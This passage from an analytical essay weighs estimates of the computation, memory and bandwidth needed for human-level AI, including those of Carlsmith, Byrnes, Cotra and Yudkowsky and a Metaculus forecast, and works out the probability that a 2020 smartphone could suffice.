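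The same test doesn't exclude the Cray-1, whose 8 MB of memory exceeds their highest estimate of 5.1 MB. Cogliati thinks the Cray-1 is probably too small, partly because evolution hasn't produced general intelligence in the fruit fly, which has about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and which he considers roughly comparable to a Cray-1. But evolution selected flies for living as flies, so their lack of general intelligence is poor evidence about the best program for hardware of that size. Programmers have had such computers for decades without producing general intelligence, which is better evidence, though mainly about how hard the program is to find.

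The top-ten supercomputer that Cogliati considers almost certainly sufficient is 2.4 trillion times as fast as the Commodore 64 that he considers almost certainly insufficient. He suggests narrowing this gap with safer experiments, such as finding the smallest computer that can play chess or Go at expert level. Another experiment would use a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. People have designed a pattern of 94,794 cells that can compute and build copies of itself, and the experiment would measure how much hardware a program needs to invent such a pattern for a grid with unfamiliar rules. Success on a small computer would show that the task needs no more hardware than that, but if the program failed, a better one might still succeed on the same computer.

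The need to process input has come up mainly as an objection to Yudkowsky's 286. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* reports a critic's argument that the chip is too slow to do even a few operations on every pixel of a video. The critic's example is catching a ball thrown from a few metres away, using three grey images of 320 by 240 pixels. Finding the ball might take nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel. On a 12.5-megahertz 286, a multiplication takes 13 cycles and an addition takes 7, so one image requires

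76,800 × 9 × (13 + 7) ÷ (12.5×10⁶) ≈ 1.1 seconds.

By the time the chip had processed all three images, the ball would have landed.

An engineer who had written vision software replied that a sensible program wouldn't examine every pixel. It could look at one pixel in 16, find the likely place and then follow only that part of the picture. At the same processing time per pixel, the first image would take 0.07 seconds. The critic had calculated the time for one method when another would be much faster, which is the usual problem with arguments that a computer is too slow.

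Byrnes's objection about memory is harder to avoid. He doubts that the 286's 16 MB can hold the knowledge needed to do what people do in a complicated world. A program can sometimes recompute a fact instead of storing it, but he thinks the 286 is too slow for that to make up for the limited memory.

None of these limits comes close to ruling out a 2020 phone. The phone's free memory is 40 times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers, and the raw signals from one eye would take up 0.5% of its memory bandwidth.

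### The case for very low requirements

In his 2007 article, McCarthy wrote that he believed the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough for human-level AI, if only people knew how to program them. In 1977, the Cray-1 was among the fastest computers. The phone's graphics processor is about 6,000 times as fast as a Cray-1, and the phone has 1,000 times as much memory. The article is a revised version, so McCarthy may have had even older computers in mind.

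McCarthy thought that when a computer needs a great deal of calculation to match people at a task, this is a sign that programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. His main example was chess. Using known methods, a computer had to search 200 million positions per second to beat the world champion, and he expected better programs to need far fewer. He was largely right about chess, judging by the small networks that now play it. But programmers trained those networks on enormous numbers of games, without first understanding the mechanisms he hoped to discover.

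McCarthy's confidence in old hardware seems to have varied. BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* quotes an early statement in which he allowed that computers of the time might lack the speed and memory for many of the brain's functions, though he already considered programming the main obstacle. In a set of lecture slides, he wrote that another thousandfold increase in speed would not produce human-level AI without new ideas, which might take five years or 500. He never published a count of the operations that the right program would need, so his view remains an expert judgement that nobody can check.

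Yudkowsky made his remark about the 286 after Ngo asked how much better software could get on existing hardware. In the same exchange, he added that he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually got human-level AI onto a home computer from 1995, though he thought it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to come close. Cogliati guesses that such a computer would have had a 90-megahertz Pentium processor.

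Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim. Yudkowsky has defended a weaker one, that a mind as capable as a person's could run on fewer operations than the brain puts to use. His main argument is that the brain may need many of these operations only because its neurons are slow. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, so anything the brain does in a fraction of a second takes at most about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing a vast number of things at once. A fast processor can imitate many slow ones by doing their work in turn, but many slow processors can't always speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. Yudkowsky also argues that evolution has had little time to refine the abilities that set people apart from other animals.

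These are good reasons to doubt that the brain's method needs the least computation, but they don't show how much less another method could need. The phone also gets most of its speed from doing many things at once. It runs at roughly a billion cycles per second, so it reaches its peak of 10¹³ operations per second only by performing about 10,000 operations in every cycle. A program in which each step depended on the one before would leave nearly all of that capacity idle.

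### Byrnes's factor of 100

Byrnes thinks a program that used the brain's learning methods directly might need about 100 times less compute than one that simulated neurons. He compares this to two ways a laptop could multiply two numbers. It can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip doing so, which is orders of magnitude slower because the simulation has to track thousands of transistors and wires. He later added the example of Super Nintendo emulators, where a faithful one needed 120 times the clock speed of a loose one.

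The figure of 100 is an admitted guess, and the console story supports it less well than it seems to. The factor of 120 is the difference between two ways of imitating a console, and even the looser imitations ran on processors about eight times as fast as the console's own. The brain equivalent would be to divide the computation needed for a very detailed simulation by 100. But Byrnes's estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second already leaves out most of the detail, because it allows only one operation for each spike that reaches a synapse. To reduce that estimate by another factor of 100, a program would have to replace 100 of those spikes with a single operation.

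The calculator is a better comparison because the laptop does the same job in fewer steps. It can do this because its processor has a circuit for multiplication and engineers know that the calculator was only multiplying. Nobody has an equally clear description of what a piece of cortex does. If much of that activity turns out to be simple bookkeeping, a factor of 100 could be too low.

Byrnes's estimate also depends on how good people are at finding the program. Some expect AI to become far more efficient than the brain, because evolution favors immediate advantages and hardly selected people for writing code or inventing technology. Others expect AI to remain far less efficient, because evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery that programmers will struggle to reproduce. Byrnes mostly rejects the second view, because he thinks the brain has some tuning but no more than a small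 team could work out by trial and error. Still, his list of ways he could be badly wrong begins with the possibility that researchers will miss an important principle of the brain's design. They might then reach human level by brute force, using many times as much computation.

### A short program can still be expensive

The pseudonymous blogger lsusr claims in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* that the brain uses a learning method very different from today's neural networks, and that a handful of scientific papers about as long and difficult as Einstein's 1905 papers could describe it. Once the mathematics is public, lsusr predicts, people will have it running at scale within ten years, and within another ten a start-up will be able to afford a system smarter than any person.

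The sequel, *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, argues by elimination that the obstacle is a missing theoretical insight. The internet already holds more data than a person's genes and life experience together, lsusr thinks more hardware won't bring existing methods to human level, and turning a mathematical method into software is easy. lsusr calls the belief that the insight is short "just gut instinct", and expects no superintelligence before 2121 if it is wrong. The post puts the probability that a start-up could run the resulting method on ordinary hardware above 50%, though specialised chips would be much more efficient.

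Biology offers some evidence that the method is short. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it contains at most 750 MB of information. Any design a newborn's brain starts with has to come from the genome and the cells that read it. The whole genome would fit in 15% of the phone's free memory.

But you can tell very little from a program's length about how much computation it needs. An extreme example is AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal agent. It fits into a single equation, but the agent would have to consider every possible program that might explain what it sees, which no computer can do. Evolution is also simple to describe, but it needed an immense number of organisms. A commenter on lsusr's first post thought it 75% likely that a few papers could describe the brain's method, but well under 5% likely that it would be running at scale within ten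 years of publication. The commenter's reason was that a neuron has thousands of connections and a transistor perhaps ten. That comparison is crude, since a chip can reuse the same transistors billions of times per second. The prediction also assumes the hardware a start-up could afford, which is far more than one phone.

### Whether brain-like programs suit ordinary chips

The brain's own method might be a poor fit for the chips people have. A commenter on Byrnes's post accepts that about 10¹⁴ spikes reach synapses each second, but says that matching them on a graphics card would take far more than 10¹⁴ operations per second. Graphics cards reach their advertised speeds only on full tables of numbers. In the cortex, each neuron connects to at most a tenth of the neurons near it, so a full table of the possible connections would have about 10¹⁵ entries, mostly zeros. If the card updated the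 whole table 100 times per second, it would need

10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations per second,

a thousand times the number of spikes. At its sustained speed, the phone would take more than five hours to do one second's worth.

A program could instead store only the real connections and process only the spikes that occur. Memory bandwidth would then limit it, and the commenter calculates that it would need 100 RTX 4090s. In a footnote, lsusr considers a similar possibility, that the methods behind superintelligence run badly on ordinary computers, and finds it unlikely because ordinary computers are universal. But universality means only that a computer can run any program given enough time and memory, which doesn't rule out a slowdown of a thousand times or more.

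Byrnes's main answer is that an AI doesn't have to copy the brain's circuits. The commenter thinks this overlooks how alike the two already are, citing studies in which activity in the brain's language areas partly matches activity inside language models. If both do much the same calculation, the commenter argues, the brain just does it in a larger and sparser way. Byrnes replies with a thought experiment about scientists who know only fully connected networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. In his example, the visual cortex is really a convolutional network, which reuses the same small detectors across the whole image. The scientists would find similar features in similar layers of the cortex and their own networks, and wrongly conclude that the cortex was fully connected. They would also overestimate how many parameters the job needs.

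This answer supports the possible-program claim, since an efficient design may exist that looks nothing like the cortex. It gives less support for using the brain's operation count as a limit for ordinary chips, because that count applies only to a program that uses the chip about as well as the brain uses its neurons.

### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to turn estimates about the brain into a forecast. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra considers six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train such a system, based on the brain, the genome, a human lifetime and the whole of evolution.

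Her central estimate for running the system is 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second (the amount of thinking a person does in one second). This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she judged that the neural network designs of 2020 were not as good as the brain's.

To get the number of parameters, she estimates how hard each one works. In typical networks, a parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations each time the network runs. She expects a transformative system to run between 0.1 and 10 times per second, based on the firing rates of synapses, the speed of human speech and reading, and human reaction times. Multiplying these gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She uses about 30:

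10¹⁶ ÷ 30 ≈ 3×10¹⁴ parameters.

At its sustained speed, the phone would need 33 minutes for each subjective second. At 4 bits each, the parameters would take up 150 TB, or 30,000 times the phone's free memory. The parameter count is also nearly 200 times that of the largest open model Li tested.

These figures don't describe the least hardware that could work. Cotra asks what researchers would need if they scaled up the kinds of network they had in 2020, and she notes that a program can in theory do a great deal of computing with very few parameters. Byrnes suspects that many high forecasts on Metaculus rest on a stronger assumption, that algorithms won't improve in any important way before human-level AI arrives. Anyone who assumes this is estimating the hardware that present methods need, and a phone could fall short of that even if it could run a better program.

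### Yudkowsky's objection to brain-based estimates

Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach. In his view, the computing power that AI requires depends on how much people know about building it, and falls as they learn more. The brain provides only one figure, for a design that evolution produced by very different means. He parodies the approach with a prediction that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw about 20 watts, as the brain does. Nobody would make this prediction, because everyone can see that brains and computers use energy differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, but people overlook this because they don't know how a brain uses it or how a future AI would.

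The parody shows that two systems with equal resources need not have equal abilities. But a computer that can perform all the relevant operations of a brain, with the necessary memory and communication, can run a simulation of it, while drawing the same power as a brain does not guarantee this. The brain's operation count can therefore serve as an upper limit on the operations needed, and Yudkowsky himself expects the true requirement to be lower.

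Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against using the brain as a central estimate, as Moravec did and as Cotra does with an adjustment. He imagines Moravec answering that engineers are not so much worse than evolution, and should need no more than 10 or 100 times the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky replies that, if so, computers should already match the agility and vision of spiders. Another possible answer is that people have to start somewhere, and that a wide range around the brain's figure expresses suitable humility. Cotra does spread her estimates over many orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky thinks this doesn't help, because the range is still centered on an irrelevant number.

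An estimate of the brain's computing capacity is more useful the more closely the eventual program resembles a brain. It would be strange to ignore the estimate for a neural network that learns from experience and stores what it learns in connections, because the brain is the only known example of such a network at human level. The estimate is a poor guide when the kind of program is unknown. A phone with less capacity than the brain could still be sufficient, and even if a phone matched the brain, the right program might not be found for a very long time.

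### Training and the search for a program

The amount of computation needed to train a human-level AI doesn't affect whether a phone could run it, because the training could happen in a data centre. But it matters a great deal to whether anyone will find the program. Byrnes compares two ratios, about 20 from human life and several hundred million from Karnofsky, which lead to very different answers. The table assumes an AI that runs on 10¹³ operations per second, and it uses 300 million as an example from Karnofsky's range.

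| Training ÷ one year of running | Training operations | Time on the phone | Time on one A100 at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.3×10²¹ | 40 years | 4 months |
| 300 million | 9.5×10²⁸ | 600 million years | 4.8 million years |

Existing language models fall between the two. At six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token written, a model that learns from 36 trillion tokens and then writes ten per second for a year has a ratio of

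(6 × 3.6×10¹³) ÷ (2 × 3.2×10⁸) ≈ 340,000.

Karnofsky's figure is higher, and Byrnes thinks it comes from extrapolating present models to larger ones. Cotra's estimates suggest how the ratio could get so high. She multiplies the computation needed to run the model for one subjective second by the amount of practice the model needs. That amount grows with the number of parameters and with what she calls the horizon length, roughly how long the model has to act before its performance can be judged. A next-word prediction can be checked at once, but it might take years to see whether a plan for a research project worked. She considers horizon lengths from one subjective second to several years plausible, which is the main reason her median estimates of training computation range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

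One explanation for the low human ratio is that human lives are too short. Studies of language models suggest that larger models should train on more data, and by that rule a network as large as the brain should learn for millions of years. Evolution could not produce lifespans that long, so humans have large brains that learn for far less time than the rule calls for. Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He believes the brain's useful memory is much smaller than the argument requires, and he notes that people often stop improving at a skill long before they run out of time. He also expects that the cortex learns differently from language models, so the rule may not apply to it.

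The commenter who raised the problem of sparse connections finds a smaller gap between the totals. He estimates that the brain's language areas use 10²¹ to 10²² operations in learning, compared with 3×10²³ for GPT-3, which learned from nearly 1,000 times as much language. On this account, the brain is like a much larger network that learns from less data. That would make a phone less likely to be sufficient, because it has little memory to spare for a larger network.

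The ratio of 20 also leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain already has a structure shaped by natural selection over hundreds of millions of years, and researchers who don't know that structure have to search for it. The search could take many training runs, even if the final run needed little compute.

Byrnes doubts that the ratio matters much for controlling AI. Even if only a few heavily monitored companies could afford to train a human-level system, he expects its parameters to leak sooner or later, and adapting a trained system takes far less computing than building one. A high training cost therefore wouldn't keep a small enough system off people's phones for long.

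### The dispute since 2025

In 2025 Byrnes argued that language models won't reach human level however large they become, but that a more brain-like kind of AI, which nobody has invented yet, could do so on modest hardware. One critic agreed about language models and the merits of the brain's design but disagreed about the hardware. He thinks a system that understands and handles the physical world as people do needs an enormous number of connections, with only a few steps between any two neurons. He says chips with separate memory are bad at this, so he doubts that anyone with one or two graphics cards could do anything dangerous with the new design. He doesn't think the success of game programs refutes this, because a Go board is small, flat and simple.

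The critic adds that a better design may show its advantage only above a certain size. In image recognition, he says, transformers (the type of network behind language models) beat older convolutional networks only once the task is hard enough. If the same holds for a brain-like design, researchers working on small computers might discard it before learning what it can do. This makes people less likely to find a phone-sized program by experimenting on phone-sized hardware. It is weaker evidence that no such program exists, since a large system, once it worked, might still be compressed enough to fit on a phone.

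Other participants disagreed about how soon a new approach might arrive if language models stall. One saw no strong reason to expect one within five or ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's central algorithm. Another replied that experiments on the right scale have only just become affordable. He put a human lifetime of brain activity at very roughly 3×10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. He gave human-level AI around a 20% chance of arriving within ten years even if progress with language models stalled.

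That lifetime figure equals the amount of computing that went into GPT-3, which was nowhere near human level, so using that many operations doesn't guarantee human-level intelligence. The sceptic asked why researchers should expect to succeed with one lifetime's worth when evolution had used vastly more. His opponent gave some weight to both figures but less to evolution's, because he considered evolution extremely inefficient.

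## Combining the estimates and finding where the uncertainty comes from

Multiplying the lowest plausible values for the brain's number of synapses, firing rate and operations per spike gives 10¹³ operations per second, and multiplying the highest gives 10¹⁷. Both results are unlikely because each requires all three values to be extreme at once. A probability calculation shows how unlikely they are and how much the answer for a phone depends on one disputed factor.

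### A worked calculation

Carlsmith's ranges are 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per synapse per second, and 1 to 100 operations per spike. We assume each factor is evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, so a synapse count between 1×10¹⁴ and 2×10¹⁴ is as likely as one between 4×10¹⁴ and 8×10¹⁴, because each interval covers one doubling. We also assume the factors are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another.

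On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition. Every possible requirement has the form

10^(13 + a + b + c) operations per second,

where a (for synapses) and b (for the firing rate) lie between 0 and 1, and c (for operations per spike) lies between 0 and 2. The median of a + b + c is 2, so the median requirement is 10¹⁵.

For the requirement to fall below 10¹⁴, the three numbers must add up to less than 1. Picture all the combinations as points in a box measuring 1 by 1 by 2, which has a volume of 2. The points that add up to less than 1 fill a pyramid in one corner with a volume of 1/6. Their share of the box is

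(1/6) ÷ 2 = 1/12 ≈ 8%.

No combination falls below 10¹³, the phone's peak speed. The middle 90% run from about 7×10¹³ to 1.4×10¹⁶, so most of the original range is in the unlikely tails.

Byrnes would divide the requirement by about 100 for a program that uses the brain's methods without simulating its neurons. This lowers the median to 10¹³, with about 8% of the combinations below 10¹². The table shows the share of combinations that each processor could handle, counting only arithmetic.

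| Processor | Operations per second | As counted | After dividing by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, low-precision peak | 10¹³ | 0% | 50% |
| Phone, low-precision sustained | 5×10¹² | 0% | 35% |
| Phone, general-purpose peak | 10¹² | 0% | 8% |
| RTX 4090, low-precision peak | 6.6×10¹⁴ | 41% | over 99% |

Changing one disputed factor therefore takes the phone, at its peak speed, from being ruled out to having even odds of being fast enough. Byrnes says he states that factor "without justification", so it makes sense to treat it as uncertain too. If the true divisor could be anything from 1 to 100, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the phone's peak speed would be enough in about 15% of cases.

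Assuming independence affects the tails more than the median. A spike that reaches more synapses uses more energy, so a brain with more synapses may have to fire less often. If the two effects cancelled exactly, spikes would always reach synapses 10¹⁴ times per second, and no combination would fall below 10¹⁴ operations per second. If all three factors instead rose and fell together, 25% of combinations would fall below that level. The median would be 10¹⁵ in both cases.

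The calculation also leaves out the work of computing when each neuron fires, which ranges from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If the total is divided by 100, the phone's peak is enough only when the two parts add up to less than 10¹⁵ before the division, so each part must be below that. If the two parts are independent, the chance of this is at most 25%, half the figure in the table. If simple synapses go with simple neurons, the chance stays closer to 50%.

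### What more data would settle

The spread in the estimates has three sources:

- Unmeasured biology: how many synapses the brain has and how often spikes reach them.
- The level of detail that matters: how much of a neuron's activity a program has to reproduce.
- The gap between the brain's method and the best one: how much computation a different kind of program could save.

Better measurements would reduce the uncertainty about biology. Carlsmith was surprised by how uncertain many basic facts about the brain are. For example, neuroscientists widely accepted that the brain had ten glia for every neuron, until better counts put the ratio at about one to one. But even perfect measurements of synapses and firing rates would leave the number of operations per spike unknown. In the worked calculation, the middle 90% of combinations span a factor of about 200, and knowing the other two factors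 exactly would only narrow that to about 60.

Experiments can also help show which details matter, but current tools limit them. Researchers can't record or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once, so they don't know what input it receives in a working brain or how it would respond to every pattern. They also don't know what most circuits are for, which makes it hard to say when a model is good enough. Larson, from the worm simulation project, suggested that a complete simulation of a simple nervous system would help. Researchers could then simplify it step by step to find out how much complexity it needs.

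The evidence is mixed on how much of the brain's detail a program must reproduce. Neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. If the whole brain needed that precision, a program that updates every neuron each millisecond would have to update them at least 100 times as often. But one study suggests that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A program that tracked only those variables might need far less computation than any estimate based on individual neurons implies. Carlsmith would look into this possibility first if he had more time.

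Computer chips show how far a count of parts can go wrong even when the parts are fully known. The V100 chip has about 2×10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Allowing one operation per transistor per cycle gives

(2×10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 2×10¹⁹ operations per second,

but the chip performs only about 10¹⁴, so the count is 200,000 times too high. Carlsmith also describes a transistor-level simulation of the 6502, an early microprocessor that ran at about 1 megahertz. The simulated chip managed about 1 kilohertz on a computer running at roughly 1 gigahertz, or a million of the computer's cycles for each simulated one.

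These examples make a divisor of 100 look modest, but a neuron might do much more useful work than a transistor, which would leave less computation to save. Carlsmith adds that a count made at the wrong level could also be too low, if a model at that level couldn't reproduce the brain's abilities.

More data about the brain would help least with estimating how far the brain's method is from the best one. Carlsmith lists constraints on evolution that engineers can largely escape. A brain has to fit in a skull, run on little energy, grow from a compact genetic code and maintain itself, all with slow and unreliable parts. Evolution also can't redesign it from scratch. These constraints give us reason to expect that a better method exists, but people would have to find one to learn how much less computation it needs.

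Brain surgery results suggest that some tasks may not need the whole brain. In a study of 71 people who had one hemisphere removed or disconnected to treat severe seizures, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 with reported results. Even if half a brain were enough for every task, the requirement would only halve. Carlsmith doubts that the brain contains large parts that no task needs.

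### Shared assumptions behind agreeing estimates

Several estimates near the same figure seem more convincing than one, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose five estimates each have a typical error of a factor of ten. If their errors are independent, averaging their exponents reduces the typical error to

10^(1/√5) ≈ 2.8.

If 80% of the variance (a standard measure of spread) comes from an error they all share, the typical error is still

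10^√(0.8 + 0.2/5) ≈ 8.3.

Estimates of the brain's computing power share much of their evidence and reasoning. Byrnes and Cotra both build on Carlsmith's analysis, and AI Impacts' communication estimate counts the same spikes. Christiano contributed to three of Carlsmith's methods, so if he is too optimistic about simple models, the error could affect all three.

Carlsmith says he didn't analyse his ranges for synapses, firing decisions and learning fully independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent results. He began with one operation per spike, then noted that a margin of 10 to 100 would also cover various other processes. He calls his low and high ends "neither principled nor fully independent". He also thinks the way he chose experts may have favoured people who expect low requirements.

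The reasons for expecting a higher requirement are also correlated. If synapses do complicated work that no program can simplify, dendrites probably do too. A long list of possible complications should therefore carry less weight than it would if they were independent. If ten complications each have a 10% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 65% when they are independent, but only 10% when they are all real or all unreal together.

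### What three overall judgements say

The best-known overall judgements concern different things.

| Source | What it judges | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Processing power sufficient to match the brain on cognitive tasks, given the right software and enough memory and bandwidth | More likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough; under 10% that more than 10²¹ is needed |
| Byrnes, 2023 | Whether one PC with an RTX 4090 can run an AI as good at science as von Neumann, at human speed, three years after the method is widely known | 75% |
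| Metaculus, November 2025 | Processing power of a brain emulation, or of an AI that passes a strong Turing test or reaches human parity, at about human speed | Median 1.6×10¹⁷ FLOP/s; middle half from 3.5×10¹⁴ to 5.4×10¹⁹ |

Carlsmith's examples of cognitive tasks include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a paper for *Nature* within a week. He finds it plausible that less than 10¹³ FLOP/s would be enough for such tasks, even for a fairly brain-like program, if it didn't have to model every neuron and synapse. So his judgement that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough doesn't rule out a 2020 smartphone.

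Byrnes also gives 85% odds that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 will be enough for at least a fifth of human speed. He lowered his odds somewhat after hearing Cannell's criticisms about memory, and in June 2024 he stood by the current figures. On arithmetic alone, the RTX 4090 meets the requirement in over 99% of the worked combinations after dividing by Byrnes's divisor. His remaining doubts are mostly about things that calculation leaves out, such as the possibility that researchers fail to discover an important principle.

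The median forecast on Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* (2019) has changed little. It was 3×10¹⁷ in January 2023, with 108 forecasters, and about half that by November 2025, with 126. The middle half of the forecast spans a factor of about 150,000, compared with about 11 in the worked calculation. The calculation assumes that a program's work is proportional to the number of spikes at synapses, while the forecasters also have to guess what kind of program people will build.

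The forecasters put 7% of the probability below 10¹² FLOP/s and 25% below 3.5×10¹⁴. A straight line between these points on a logarithmic scale gives a roughly 14% chance that the requirement is below the phone's peak. For the 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s that Byrnes quotes for the RTX 4090, the chance is about 21%, far below his 75%.

Some of that gap comes from different definitions. A full brain emulation would count for the Metaculus question, and perhaps a brute-force language model would too. Either could take far more computation than a program designed for efficiency. Byrnes assumes researchers have found better ideas and spent years refining them. Averaging his odds with the forecasters' would therefore combine answers to different questions.

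### Scoring the phone

A phone must have enough arithmetic speed, memory, bandwidth and sustained power together. The table compares a phone's capacity with the needs of two kinds of program. The first copies every synapse, using the median figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second and half a byte per synapse. The second is the compact program that Byrnes's estimates imply, whose computing needs are calculated by counting one operation per spike and dividing the total by 100.

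| | Reference phone | Copy of every synapse | Byrnes's compact program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5×10¹² operations/s sustained | Fails: 200 times too slow | Passes: needs 10¹¹ to 10¹² |
| Memory | 5 GB free | Fails: needs 50 TB | Fails: needs 10 to 100 GB |
| Bandwidth | 40 GB/s | Fails: needs 50,000 GB/s | Passes if each byte fetched serves 2.5 to 25 operations |
| Sustained power | 4 W | Fails: needs 800 W | Passes: needs 0.08 to 0.8 W |

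The power figures are based on the phone's energy use per operation and exclude the energy for fetching data. Memory is the only test the compact program clearly fails, though it would pass if the requirement were closer to Thomas Landauer's estimate of 125 MB.

To extend the worked calculation to bandwidth, suppose Byrnes's divisor reduces the number of synapse strengths the program has to look up by a factor of 100, and each strength takes one byte. Even the least demanding combination then needs 10¹¹ bytes per second, 2.5 times what the phone can fetch. If the program could use each byte 25 times before fetching another, the phone would have enough bandwidth in half of the combinations, and enough of both bandwidth and sustained arithmetic in 26%. If the two requirements were independent, the phone would meet both in only 18%, but a low spike count reduces both.

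For memory, suppose the requirement is evenly spread on a logarithmic scale between Landauer's 125 MB and Byrnes's 100 GB. The program then fits in 5 GB with a probability of

log(5,000 ÷ 125) ÷ log(100,000 ÷ 125) ≈ 55%.

If the memory requirement is independent of the arithmetic and bandwidth requirements, the phone has a 14% chance of passing all three tests. Extending the memory range to 59 TB, to include estimates based on synapses, lowers this to 7%. But the requirements may not be independent. If Cannell is right that compact memory takes more computation to use, the programs that fit in the phone's memory may be the ones that need too much arithmetic, and the chance could fall to zero. If programs that need little memory also need little arithmetic and bandwidth, the chance could be as high as 26%.

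The limit on sustained power rules out few additional cases because the sustained arithmetic rate already accounts for heat. The phone would still need a charger to run for an eight-hour day.

The 14% also depends on Byrnes's divisor of 100 being right. Without it, the phone is too slow at arithmetic in every combination. Someone who gives the divisor a one-in-five chance of being right, and otherwise expects no saving, would put the phone's overall chance at about 3%. Using each byte 250 times instead of 25 would remove the bandwidth limit in every combination, but would raise the overall chance only to about 4%.
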